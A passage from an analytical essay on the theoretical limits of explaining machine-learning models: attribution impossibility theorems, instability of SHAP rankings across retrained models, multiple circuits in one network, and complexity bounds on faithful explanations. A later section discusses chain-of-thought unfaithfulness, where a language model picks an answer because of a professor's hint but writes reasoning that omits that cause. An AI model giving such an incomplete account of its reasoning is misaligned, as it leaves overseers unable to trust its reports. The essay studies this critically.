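The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that lack the properties it assumes. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes one such method for language models, which is neither complete nor linear. It only compares scores with one another, so adding the same constant to every score changes their sum but nothing else the method computes. Being outside the theorem doesn't show that the method's scores predict anything, since a method that gave every feature a score of zero would usually be incomplete too.

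### Simpler models make scores more informative

Background knowledge about the model can justify some of the inferences. In the one-feature example, suppose the user knows that the slope is never steeper than 1 in either direction. The model must then be a straight line between 0 and 1, which excludes the second and third models. The user can predict what happens if x decreases, but not if it increases, because the slope could still change at exactly 1. A limit on how quickly the slope changes would help the user predict the effect of an increase.

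Günther and colleagues developed this idea into a general theory. They start with the models that the user considers possible and that fit the prediction, then remove those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability that the remaining models can label a random sample of inputs in fewer ways than before. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Gradients, which are the model's slopes at the input, are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative when the slopes and curvature are small enough.

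These results extend beyond complete and linear methods. Counterfactual explanations, which show the user an input that gets a different decision, are also uninformative for differentiable functions unless there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Even an informative explanation may not tell users what they wanted to know, because "informative" only means that the explanation rules something out.

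### Adding up and describing local behaviour

One set of scores cannot in general both show how a piecewise-linear model's output responds to small changes, as gradients do, and account for the output itself. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved this in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. Networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, are piecewise-linear. Within each region of the input space, such a model has the form f(x) = w·x + b, with D weights for its D features and one constant b, the bias.

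Their first property is weak dependence on the input, which requires all inputs in the same region to get the same scores. This seems reasonable because small changes have the same effects throughout a region. The second is a broader form of completeness than the additive one. It requires some fixed formula to recover the output from the scores and the input. If the baseline's scores are also available, the formula may instead recover the difference between the output and the baseline's output.

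In the proof, each region has D + 1 parameters, but an attribution has only D scores, so two different sets of parameters must share the same scores. Under weak dependence, those scores apply throughout the region, so the formula would give the same outputs for two models whose outputs differ. For example, with one feature, f(x) = 2x and f(x) = 2x + 5 have the same slope, so anyone who sees only the slope and x can't tell which output is right.

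The count needs a condition that the proof doesn't state, such as that the scores change continuously with the parameters. A discontinuous rule could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits. Such scores would be hard to interpret, so this gap matters little in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret note that, with a baseline, the conflict disappears for linear models, for inputs in the same region as the baseline, and for ReLU networks without biases.

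Their example shows that Integrated Gradients can misrank the effects of small changes to the features. The model outputs x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are (2.5, 3.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). At all three inputs, a small increase in x₁ has three times the effect of the same increase in x₂. Yet x₂ gets the higher score at (1.5, 1.5), because most of the path from the baseline to that input lies in the region where x₂ has the larger effect.

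Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by making the explanation larger. Multiplying each input and each bias in a ReLU network by its slope gives products that sum exactly to the output. These "full gradients" satisfy both properties but require one extra number for every bias. They also handle the model that always outputs 5, since the 5 can be assigned to a bias. Condensing them into a single heat map brings the conflict back.

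### One explanation for every case

A user might instead want a single set of weights that stays correct when features are removed. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical doctor whose AI system recommends 4 units of insulin for a patient with three positive tests, A, B and C. The explanation assigns the tests weights of 1, 1 and 2. The doctor then asks about a patient with only A and B positive and expects 2 units, but the system recommends 3 and now gives A and B weights of 1.5 each.

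The "impossible trinity" theorem shows that no explanation method can be interpretable, efficient and consistent at once. An explanation is interpretable if it belongs to a chosen set of simple functions, such as weighted sums. It is efficient if it gives the same output as the model on the input being explained. A method is consistent if it gives the same explaining function for every input. The theorem assumes only that the model itself isn't in the simple set. A method with all three properties would give one simple function that matched the model on every input. That function would be the model, which contradicts the assumption.

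This is correct but close to a restatement of the definitions, and the insulin example doesn't quite illustrate it. If a patient with no positive tests gets no insulin, weights of 1.5, 1.5 and 1 fit both of the system's answers. The conflict becomes unavoidable if, for example, the system also recommends 2 units for a patient with only C. A and B would then have to total 3 and C would have to equal 2, which makes 5 for the first patient instead of 4.

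The paper's quantitative work is more useful. Zhang and colleagues give up exact efficiency and require the explanation to be accurate only on a "readable" part of the model, which can include single features and products of two or three. On film reviews, their method's error on this part was 0.174, compared with 1.390 for SHAP. Some of that advantage came from the choice of measure, which covered products of up to three features that their method fits and SHAP doesn't report. But products carry information that single scores lose. With 1 for true and 0 for false, X1 AND X2 is the product X1X2, while X1 OR X2 is X1 + X2 − X1X2, so an explanation with a separate number for the product can distinguish the two rules.

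### Why additive completeness is not causal completeness

SHAP scores for single features cannot distinguish those rules. The table shows the scores, calculated with the Shapley formula, when both factors are present and the baseline has neither. The third rule could describe a model that follows one professor's recommendation of B but treats two such recommendations as a sign of a trick.

| The model answers B if | Output with both present | Score of X1 | Score of X2 | Output without X1 |
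|---|---|---|---|---|
| both are present | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| at least one is present | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| exactly one is present | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rules give the same scores, but removing X1 changes the answer under only one of them. Under the third, both scores are zero, and their sum correctly matches the difference between the output and the baseline output, which is also zero. Yet removing either professor would change the answer to B. Additive completeness constrains only the total, where individual effects can cancel, so the explanation satisfies it while leaving out both of the influences that mattered.

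The choice of baseline can hide influences too. Suppose an instruction in the prompt tells the model to trust experts, and the baseline keeps that instruction and removes only the sentence with the professor's recommendation. The scores still add up, but they assign the whole effect to that sentence and none to the instruction that made the recommendation persuasive. Causal completeness would require the explanation to mention both.

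Critics also point to errors in the other direction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and several other methods give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with what the model is predicting. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and a second records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading reveals nothing about the signal by itself, but changing it changes the model's output. A non-zero score therefore correctly describes the model, and misleads only people who take it to mean that the second reading is associated with the signal.

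### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding first what the user needs to know, then running the model on inputs that answer that question. For the three one-feature models, a single extra run at x = 1.1 gives 1.1, 0.8 or 1, depending on the model, which nobody could work out from a score of 1. In the table, one run without X1 likewise answers the question. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes scores for groups of features instead of single ones, therefore seems unfair in describing their theorem as purely negative, with no clear suggestion of where to go next.

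Questions about a whole region of inputs take more computation to answer. A rejected applicant may want to know whether any combination of modest changes would lead to acceptance, and one way to find out is to try combinations at random. If 1% of the possible combinations would succeed, 299 tries have a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the chance that they all fail is 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%. But the share that would succeed can shrink quickly as features are added. If success requires each of ten features to be in a particular half of its range, only about one combination in 1,000 works, and a 95% chance of finding one takes about 3,100 tries.

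By comparison, Integrated Gradients needs only 20 to 300 calls to the model, according to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Exact SHAP scores for ten features need the model's output for all 1,024 subsets of those features, and averaging each over 100 background examples would take about 100,000 runs. Querying is therefore practical for a small table of features, but for an image it is practical only when the question is about a few specific changes rather than every pixel.

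To guarantee anything about a whole region of inputs, querying also requires assuming a limit on how abruptly the model's output can change. Without that limit, the output could have a spike so narrow that no realistic number of queries would find it. A question about one specific change doesn't need this assumption, since running the model on the changed input answers it.

Finally, someone has to be able to run the model. A rejected loan applicant usually can't, so the lender would have to ask what the applicant wants to know, run the queries and report the results.

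## Can an explanation stay the same across equally good models?

The explanations discussed so far each described one trained model. But developers often retrain their models, and the new version may be just as accurate while using its inputs differently. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a breast cancer dataset, each with a new random seed and data split. Two of the features, the perimeter and the area of the largest cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98. Their order in a ranking by average SHAP score flipped between models 48% of the time. The researchers' theorem, the Attribution Impossibility, shows that no ranking method can prevent such flips without giving something up.

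### The proof

Let φⱼ(f) be the importance of feature j in model f, such as the average size of its SHAP scores. A ranking is faithful to f if it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f). It is stable if it is the same for every model. Completeness here means ranking completeness, which rules out ties.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For two interchangeable features j and k, it requires a model f with φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and another model f′ with φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′). The proof is short:

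1. Suppose that a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. By completeness, it puts one of the two features above the other. Say that j is above k.
2. By stability, the ranking for f′ also has j above k.
3. But k is more important in f′, so faithfulness requires k to be above j, which is a contradiction. If the ranking had put k first, f would give the same contradiction.

Under this strict definition of faithfulness, the proof doesn't need completeness. Faithfulness to f requires ranking j above k, and faithfulness to f′ requires ranking k above j, so a tie is faithful to neither. A tie avoids the contradiction only if "faithful" means that the ranking never reverses a model's order, and then the proof does need all three properties. (This follows from the definitions and isn't in the paper.) The weaker meaning is the one that fits the rest of the paper.

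In an appendix, Caraker and colleagues call this kind of demand "trivially impossible", because a fixed ranking can't agree with models that disagree. The important question is whether real models have the Rashomon property, and there is a simple argument that many do. Suppose that swapping two features, j and k, leaves the statistics of the data unchanged. If a model relies more on j, exchanging those two inputs gives an equally accurate model that relies more on k.

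This argument doesn't require the features to be correlated. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated credit scores from four independent features, two of which had nearly equal true importance (25 for credit utilisation and 24 for delinquencies). A random forest ranked utilisation higher, and a support vector machine ranked delinquencies higher, by 22.9 to 22.7. Correlation makes the disagreement larger, because a good model can use either of two features that carry almost the same information and ignore the other, whereas it would need both if they were independent and both mattered.

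### What the computer checked

Caraker and colleagues verified their results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The check confirmed that the contradiction follows from the Rashomon property without any further axioms, but it can't establish that a particular class of models has the property.

Other results in the paper rest on up to 16 added axioms, some of which describe gradient boosting. This method builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The axioms imply that the feature the first tree picks will be 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as its correlated partner, where ρ is the correlation. For ρ = 0.9, the factor is 5.3. In experiments, the trees used one feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, depending on their depth. The deduction is valid, but the axioms describe real training only roughly, and the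 paper presents such figures as order-of-magnitude predictions. Lean did expose two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms.

### Averaging and ties

Caraker and colleagues claim that only two families of methods are possible. One ranks the features of a single model, and its order for interchangeable features can flip up to half the time. The other averages the scores of many separately trained models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied. But a method could also average the scores and then break ties alphabetically, which would make the ranking stable and complete but contradict about half of the models. The paper reasonably dismisses such rankings as suboptimal, but they are still possible.

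Averages over a limited number of models are almost never exactly equal, so in practice someone has to decide when two features count as tied. The paper uses a statistical test, which reports a tie if the gap between the averages is small compared with its uncertainty. If the features do differ slightly, enough models will reveal it. For an average to get the order wrong no more than 5% of the time, the number of models must be about

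M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the true gap in importance and σ is the standard deviation of the gap from model to model. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the perimeter and area in the cancer data, Δ is only about 0.15σ, so it takes about 120.

The measured results for that pair look better than they are. Averages of 25 models flipped 30% of the time, and averages of 50 never did. But the experiment had only 50 models, so if the researchers drew them without replacement, every average of 50 was identical and no flip was possible.

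Averaging over 25 models requires training all 25. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five and adding more only when some pairs look unstable, which they estimate would take about 12 models on average. Training that many is practical for a small table of data but not for a large language model. The benefit also varies. A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), reports that averaging raised a stability score from 0.339 to 0.925 on the cancer data, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 on California house prices, where there was little instability to remove.

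### How common is the problem?

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, three or more of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about the order of the two features. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

The survey had little statistical power for borderline cases. If 10% of all possible models would reverse a pair, a sample of 20 contains three or more of them only 32% of the time. Elsewhere the paper gives the power as about 60%, but its table shows that figure for a true rate of 15%. Caraker and colleagues conclude that 68% is a conservative lower bound.

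I don't think that follows, because a single pair is enough to make a dataset count as unstable. A pair with a true rate of 5%, which is below the threshold, still gets flagged 7.5% of the time. If a dataset has 20 such pairs and they vary independently, the chance that at least one gets flagged is 79%. This may partly explain why 93% of the datasets with 20 or more features were unstable, compared with 35% of the smaller ones.

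Correlated features flip only if they are also similar in importance. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and the order never changed. It isn't clear how similar the features must be. For two features with a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differ by 0.2, the flip rate was 48% in one of the paper's experiments and zero in another.

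### Should different models get the same explanation?

Suppose two credit models are equally accurate, but one relies mainly on income and the other on the debt-to-income ratio. A faithful explanation has to rank income above the ratio for the first model and below it for the second. These explanations don't contradict each other, because they are about different models. A single ranking for both would have to misdescribe one of them or tie the two features instead of ordering them.

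Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, propose a principle they call model relativism. Under this principle, two models' explanations should differ when their mechanisms differ and match when their mechanisms match. For example, if two models make similar predictions but only one uses applicants' sex, a regulator needs explanations that reveal the difference.

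Their own test, AXE, can't always do this. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks how well those features alone predict the model's output. The test caught every attempt in their experiments to disguise a discriminatory model. But if two features are almost copies of each other, either one will predict the output equally well, whichever the model uses. AXE would then give nearly the same score to a right explanation and a wrong one, in just the cases where the Attribution Impossibility matters most. (This follows from how the test works and is not a finding of the paper.)

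Averaging scores across models can also produce an explanation that describes none of them. If half of the models give two features scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other half give them 0.2 and 0.8, the averages are 0.5 and 0.5. *EvoXplain* (2025) points out that researchers usually assess interpretability on one trained model or on an average over several, and so assume that accurate models all reason in one stable way. Caraker and colleagues themselves recommend that anyone debugging a particular model report its own scores, with a warning about instability.

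They also acknowledge that faithfulness and stability serve different goals, since faithfulness concerns what one model learned and stability concerns what models of that kind learn in general. Their theorem shows that a single ranking can't always serve both goals. They compare it to the fairness theorems, but those put several conditions on one score, whereas stability depends on comparing one model with others. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how faithful an explanation of one model can be.

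The paper sometimes overlooks this distinction. It describes an audit that uses SHAP to check whether a lending model relies on postcodes as a stand-in for race, and warns that the conclusion depends on the random seed and not on the model's actual reliance. But the seed affects the reliance too. If one model uses postcodes and its retrained successor doesn't, an auditor may be right to reach different conclusions about them.

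### When is stability across models worth having?

Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that stability matters when people use an explanation to learn about the world. The paper discusses work by Dong and Rudin, who studied many almost equally accurate models of the recidivism data behind the COMPAS dispute. In models where race was more important, criminal history was less important. A single model in which race has little importance therefore gives an auditor weak evidence about the role of race in the data. A pattern that appears in all the good models is better evidence, both for auditors and for scientists looking for hypotheses to test.

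Explanations are also used to justify decisions. People who are refused a loan will probably take the explanation as a reason why the refusal was right, and Hancox-Li thinks that giving them only one of a hundred equally good explanations withholds something important. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues, 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging across the models gave each applicant one stable reason, but the lender made its decisions with a particular model. If that model relied on salary and ignored bonuses, an averaged explanation saying that both counted against the applicant would be false. The lender could instead give the model's actual reason and add that equally accurate models would have produced different ones.

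Hancox-Li also warns of a moral hazard. A company could train many models and deploy the one that seems to give race the least importance. Its explanation might be perfectly faithful to the deployed model, but an auditor could detect the selection only by comparing that model with the rejected ones. For this purpose the auditor should ask for the alternatives rather than an average, which would hide their differences.

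### Several mechanisms in one network

Even a single trained model can have several explanations that fit equally well. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find an algorithm that a network implements and the neurons that implement it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's criteria pick out a single explanation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and then searched it exhaustively.

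One way to search is to look for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right outputs when run alone. This network contained 85 perfect circuits, and each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. Another way is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its intermediate steps, so that altering a step has the same effect as altering the matching neurons. The researchers tried two algorithms. Both matched perfectly, and together they could be mapped onto the network in 159 ways.

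The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number, but preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

Some of these explanations are compatible. A circuit that works alone is sufficient, and a network can contain many sufficient circuits, just as a 7–4 vote contains seven sufficient groups of six supporters. All 85 circuits can therefore be accurately described as sufficient. Two different algorithms are harder to reconcile. XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and a mechanistic explanation is supposed to establish which the network uses. The objection about different models doesn't apply, since there is only one model here. Either the criteria are too weak, or the network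 implements both algorithms.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether uniqueness matters. Any explanation that lets people predict and control a network is enough if that is all they want, but people who want to understand the network may need stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of its internal states and justify every part it leaves out. The counts come from toy networks and are not a general theorem. However, the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest cases.

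### Reporting a set of explanations

If any single explanation would be an arbitrary choice, a natural response is to report several. Li proposed this in July 2026 and defined the set as

{E : d(E, E_S) ≤ θ and f_E is a near-optimal model}

Here E_S is the true explanation of the data, d measures the distance from it, θ is a tolerance, and f_E is the model with explanation E as part of its input. In Li's method, a language model writes an explanation of a table of data, uses it to make predictions, and revises it when the predictions are wrong. To get varied explanations, the method rewords the prompt and hides a random 20% of the features in each round.

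Li calls an explanation faithful if it is close to the true patterns in the data, so the set is mainly a way of learning about the population. Li distinguishes this from explaining the fitted model, the sample or the underlying causes. The method's last step combines the set into one explanation, which could hide disagreements again. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* instead proposes selecting a few good models whose attributions differ.

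The Attribution Impossibility applies only to single rankings, so it doesn't rule out giving a set of explanations. If each explanation is labeled with the model it describes, all of them can be faithful. But someone has to decide how accurate a model must be to count as equally good, and a looser standard allows more explanations. Readers also may not like having several explanations. Hancox-Li mentions an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people could explore several explanations of a model, and most participants didn't trust the tool. A shorter report could include only the comparisons on which all the good models agree, but like averaging, it would leave interchangeable features unranked.

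### Retraining a model or sampling it twice

Explanations can also change even when the model stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs of SHAP can explain the same decision by the same model in substantially different ways. Since the runs explain the same thing, two that rank the features in opposite orders can't both be right. When Caraker and colleagues ran SHAP 20 times on one neural network, the order was unstable for 11% of feature pairs, compared with 87% across 20 separately trained networks. Using four times as many background examples reduced the 11% to 4%, but no amount of sampling would remove the differences between the networks.

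Retraining can also change which words a language model attends to. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times and ranked words by the attention they received. For 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs, such as "not" and "bad", the order changed in more than 10% of comparisons. A pair passes that threshold if just one of the five models orders it differently, and the researchers treat the result only as suggestive.

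Two chains of thought sampled from one language model come from the same weights, but the text of each can be part of the process that produces its answer. Suppose a model answers the hinted Huhulian question twice. In one run it multiplies 24% by 30% and answers D, and in the other it takes 24% as a share of all Huhulians and answers B. If each answer depended on the text before it, the model reasoned differently in the two runs, and both chains of thought can be faithful. This resembles retraining, except that sampling a second chain of thought takes very little compute.

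Now suppose the model had settled on B because of the professor before it wrote anything, and it answered B both times. One chain of thought cites the professor and the other cites only the 24%. These are two accounts of the same decision, as with repeated runs of SHAP, and the second leaves out the reason for it. A reader can't tell which situation applies by comparing the texts. Someone has to edit the chains of thought and see whether the answers change.

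Sampling many chains of thought shows how often the model gives each reason, but not which reason it used in a particular run. Turning off random sampling doesn't show this either. When Caraker and colleagues removed the random choices from their gradient boosting, all 50 models gave identical rankings. Similarly, a language model without random sampling should repeat its chain of thought with the same omissions.

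## Can a completely faithful explanation be short, and can anyone find it?

Models may leave some influences out of an explanation because a full account would be too long. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that a decision can depend on more factors than anyone could reasonably write down. People omit factors when they explain their own decisions, and the post argues that there is no reason to expect more of language models. Whether this excuses a particular omission depends on how many words the missing part would have taken, which we can estimate by counting.

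### How many words does a full account need?

An explanation that is L bits long can distinguish at most 2^L cases, because there are only 2^L strings of that length. Suppose that k yes/no factors might have influenced a yes/no answer. Stating which factors mattered takes k bits, one for each factor. Stating what the answer would be under every combination of factors takes one bit per combination, or 2^k bits. With two factors, there are four combinations and therefore 16 possible rules, including AND and OR, so it takes four bits to specify one rule.

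The second number doubles with each added factor. If an English word carries about ten bits, a 300-word chain of thought carries about 3,000, which is enough to cover every combination of 11 factors (2,048 bits) but not of 12 (4,096 bits). Ten bits is a rough assumption, but even at 32 bits a word, about what it takes to store English as plain characters, 300 words would cover only 13 factors.

Single influences take much less space to report. With 3,000 bits, an explanation could mark each of 3,000 factors on an agreed list as relevant or irrelevant. Without such a list, it could name 300 factors at one word each. Mentioning the professor's recommendation takes about ten words. A lack of space therefore can't justify leaving the professor out of a chain of thought, although it might justify leaving out how the professor's influence depended on everything else in the prompt.

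The limit of 11 factors applies to arbitrary rules, but many rules have a structure that makes them easy to describe. "The model answers B if at least seven of the 12 factors are present" covers all 4,096 combinations in a few words. More generally, a model might give each factor a weight and answer B if the total for the factors present reaches some threshold. For k factors, where k is at least two, there are at most 2^(k²) different rules of this kind, so 144 bits are enough to identify any such rule with 12 factors. Most rules provably have no short description, but the rules that a language model has learned may be among the exceptions.

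The limit also loosens if we allow mistakes. For an arbitrary rule with 12 factors, an explanation could use 2,999 bits to record the correct answers for 2,999 of the 4,096 combinations, and one bit to give the more common answer among the other 1,097. It would be wrong about at most 548 combinations, or 13% of the total. Allowing mistakes helps less as the number of factors grows. Twenty factors have over a million combinations, and for almost every rule on them, the best 3,000-bit explanation is right only about 53% of the time.

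### The quadrilemma

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on a list of factors. They call it a quadrilemma because it involves four conditions that can't all hold:

- the AI works in a complex environment;
- it performs well;
- people can interpret the explanation;
- the explanation is completely faithful.

Nobody has an exact definition of interpretability, so some researchers use shortness instead. A short explanation may still be baffling, but people can't read or remember an extremely long one. So if no short explanation exists, no interpretable one does either.

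They measured complexity with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. The string "01" repeated a million times is two million characters long, but one line of code can print it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. A typical random string has no pattern, so the shortest program for it is about as long as the string. The conditional version, C(y | x), is the length of the shortest program that produces the output y from the input x.

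They measure performance by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability that the model gives to the correct output, so a better model has a lower perplexity. If that probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and its base-2 logarithm is 3 bits.

Finally, they call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes. If ℓ is the length of such an explanation in bits, then

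log perplexity + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

The constant c is the same for all models, prompts and outputs. In the proof it is negative, so it weakens the bound somewhat.

The proof turns the explanation into part of a program for the output:

1. Use the explanation to calculate the probability of every output for the prompt x.
2. Lay the outputs end to end on a line from 0 to 1, and give each a stretch as long as its probability. Any output can then be identified by a point inside its stretch. An output with a probability of 1/8 has a stretch of length 1/8, and three binary digits plus a few extra are enough to specify such a point. In general, the number of digits is close to the log perplexity.
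3. Join the explanation, these digits and a fixed decoding program together. The result is a program that produces y from x.
4. By definition, no such program is shorter than C(y | x), so the combined length must be at least that. The term 2 log(ℓ + 1) pays for marking where the explanation ends and the digits begin.

If the output is complex and the model still predicts it well, step 2 has few digits, so the explanation has to contain the rest of the information. Suzuki and Wang conclude that most users can't simplify the environment and won't accept a bad model or an unreadable explanation. They therefore advise researchers and regulators to give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application.

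### How long must the explanation be?

The inequality is correct but often weak. A program can always contain the output and print it, so C(y | x) can't be much greater than the length of y, and the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output. Suzuki and Wang do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definitions. If the output is one of five letters, the bound is at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, plus a constant, which is no real constraint. If the output is a 300-word chain of thought, the bound is at most roughly another 300 words, which people can read.

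Often the bound is lower still. Suppose the correct output is the result of 1,000 fair coin tosses. Its complexity is about 1,000 bits, but no model can predict it, so the log perplexity is also 1,000 bits. The two cancel, and the inequality doesn't constrain the explanation. It does so only when a model confidently produces something that a short program couldn't work out from the prompt. For example, if a model recites a long poem from memory, anyone who wants to calculate the probability of that output needs an explanation that contains the poem in some form.

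For a single prompt, complete faithfulness in this sense can also be easy to achieve and almost useless. If the model answers the hinted question with B 90% of the time and D 10% of the time, then "B 90%, D 10%" is a completely faithful explanation. It gives the probability of every output but doesn't mention the professor or any other reason. The definition concerns what the model does, whereas people who ask for a faithful chain of thought want to know why. Suzuki and Wang suggest closing this gap by counting the model's internal values as part of its output. That would make the output much longer and could also raise the bound.

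The quadrilemma is more convincing for an explanation of everything a model does than for an explanation of a single output. The published inequality considers one output at a time, but the same proof works for a batch of prompts. For example, a model might have memorised a million unrelated ten-digit phone numbers. Each number contains about 33 bits, so no single prompt can require an explanation much longer than that. An explanation that covers all the prompts must let a reader calculate every number, which takes about 33 million bits, or 3.3 million words at ten bits a word.

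A complete explanation of a model's behaviour does exist, since its code and weights determine everything it does. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small model with seven billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits, even at only four bits per parameter. Someone reading at a normal speed for 24 hours a day would get through about four billion bits a year, so they would need about seven years to finish. It is reasonable to give up on a readable account of the whole model, but a readable account of one answer could still include every cause, because an explanation of why the model answered B can leave out unrelated information the model has stored, such as phone numbers.

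### How much error must a short explanation have?

Suzuki and Wang treat complete faithfulness as all or nothing, and they list a graded version as future work. Rao (2025) took up the graded question in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, but for a different kind of explanation, a simpler program that stands in for the model. By Rao's "complexity gap theorem", any such program with a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must differ from it on some input. This follows directly from the definition, because if the two agreed on every input, the shorter program would also compute the model's outputs, and the model's complexity couldn't be higher. But the two might differ only on a single input that nobody will ever use.

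Rao therefore also asks how small the error can be for an explanation of a given length. One result concerns a random yes/no rule with n yes/no inputs, for which a full table of answers takes 2^n bits. Rao's counting argument shows that an explanation up to about 18% as long as the table will almost certainly be wrong in at least a quarter of cases. With 12 inputs, that length is roughly 700 bits, or 70 words. Rao claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which is too strong. An explanation could copy 60% of the table, give the more common answer for the rest, and be wrong in at most 20% of cases.

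Models whose outputs change gradually are easier to approximate, but the number of inputs still matters. Rao's method divides the space of inputs into a grid and records one output for each cell. Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1, moving between two points in this space changes the output by at most the distance between them, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable. With two inputs, 64 cells are enough. With ten inputs, the method needs about a trillion. These counts apply to one general method, and some models can be described much more briefly. If the output is a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a constant, eleven numbers describe it exactly.

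An explanation that only has to be accurate near one input can be much shorter. If the output hardly changes in that neighbourhood, a single number is enough. Rao claims that short local explanations exist for larger neighbourhoods too, but the proof has a gap. It uses a program that returns a different value for each part of the neighbourhood, but doesn't count the bits needed to store those values.

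Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a more flexible way to combine length and accuracy. They divide the length of a model's full description into the length of the explanation and the length of the corrections that would make it exact. Suppose a model answers B whenever at least seven of 12 factors are present, except in three combinations. The general rule takes one sentence, and each exception takes 12 bits to specify. An explanation that stated only the rule would be slightly unfaithful, because it would need 36 bits of corrections.

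Under their proposal, people first decide how much error they can accept, then look for the shortest explanation within that limit. They can measure the error on the inputs that matter for a particular use. The error also has to be small for each part of the model that the explanation describes, not just for the final output. This seems a better target than complete faithfulness, because leaving out a rare exception adds little error, while leaving out a cause that changes many answers adds a lot.

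### Short explanations with a guarantee

Even a short explanation of one decision can establish something about a region of inputs. Günther and colleagues found two kinds that remain informative, by their definition discussed earlier, for decision trees of any depth. One is a perfect anchor, a rule such as "income below 20,000 and debt above 5,000" that guarantees the same decision for everyone it covers. The other is the closest possible counterfactual, which guarantees that no nearer input gets a different decision.

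Without the guarantee, both become uninformative. If a rule holds for only 99% of the people it covers, the exceptions could be anywhere, so the rule doesn't determine the decision for any particular set of other people. Günther and colleagues proved that any finite number of SHAP scores, gradients or ordinary counterfactuals is as uninformative as one if the model could be arbitrarily complex. A sufficiently complex model can match all of them in tiny regions around the explained points and do anything elsewhere.

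This standard is strict, because an explanation counts as informative only if it rules something out with certainty. Most people would learn a lot from a rule that holds 99% of the time. Günther and colleagues leave to future work a version based on high probability and an extension from tabular data to text. Their results do show why guarantees are valuable, but guarantees take a lot of computation. In practice, programs that search for counterfactuals use shortcuts, so the one they find isn't guaranteed to be the closest.

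### Short explanations that are hard to find

With yes/no features, a perfect anchor is a sufficient set, as defined earlier. The full set of features is always sufficient, so a smallest sufficient set always exists, and it may contain only two or three features. How hard that smallest set is to find depends on the model.

The easiest case is a perceptron, which adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a perceptron answers B at seven points or more, and four factors worth 5, 4, 2 and 1 points are all present. We can find a smallest sufficient set by adding factors from largest to smallest until they reach the threshold by themselves. The largest gives only 5 points, but adding the second brings the total to 9, so two factors are enough. In a network with several layers, a factor's effect can depend on all the others, so this method no longer works. If 30 factors lie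 outside a proposed set, checking every combination of them takes about a billion runs of the model.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) classifies the first two problems in the table, and *Even-if Explanations* (2024) classifies the third. "Easy" means the time needed to solve the problem grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

| Problem | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
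|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a set is sufficient | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Find a smallest sufficient set | easy | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find the smallest change that alters the answer | easy | easy | NP-complete |

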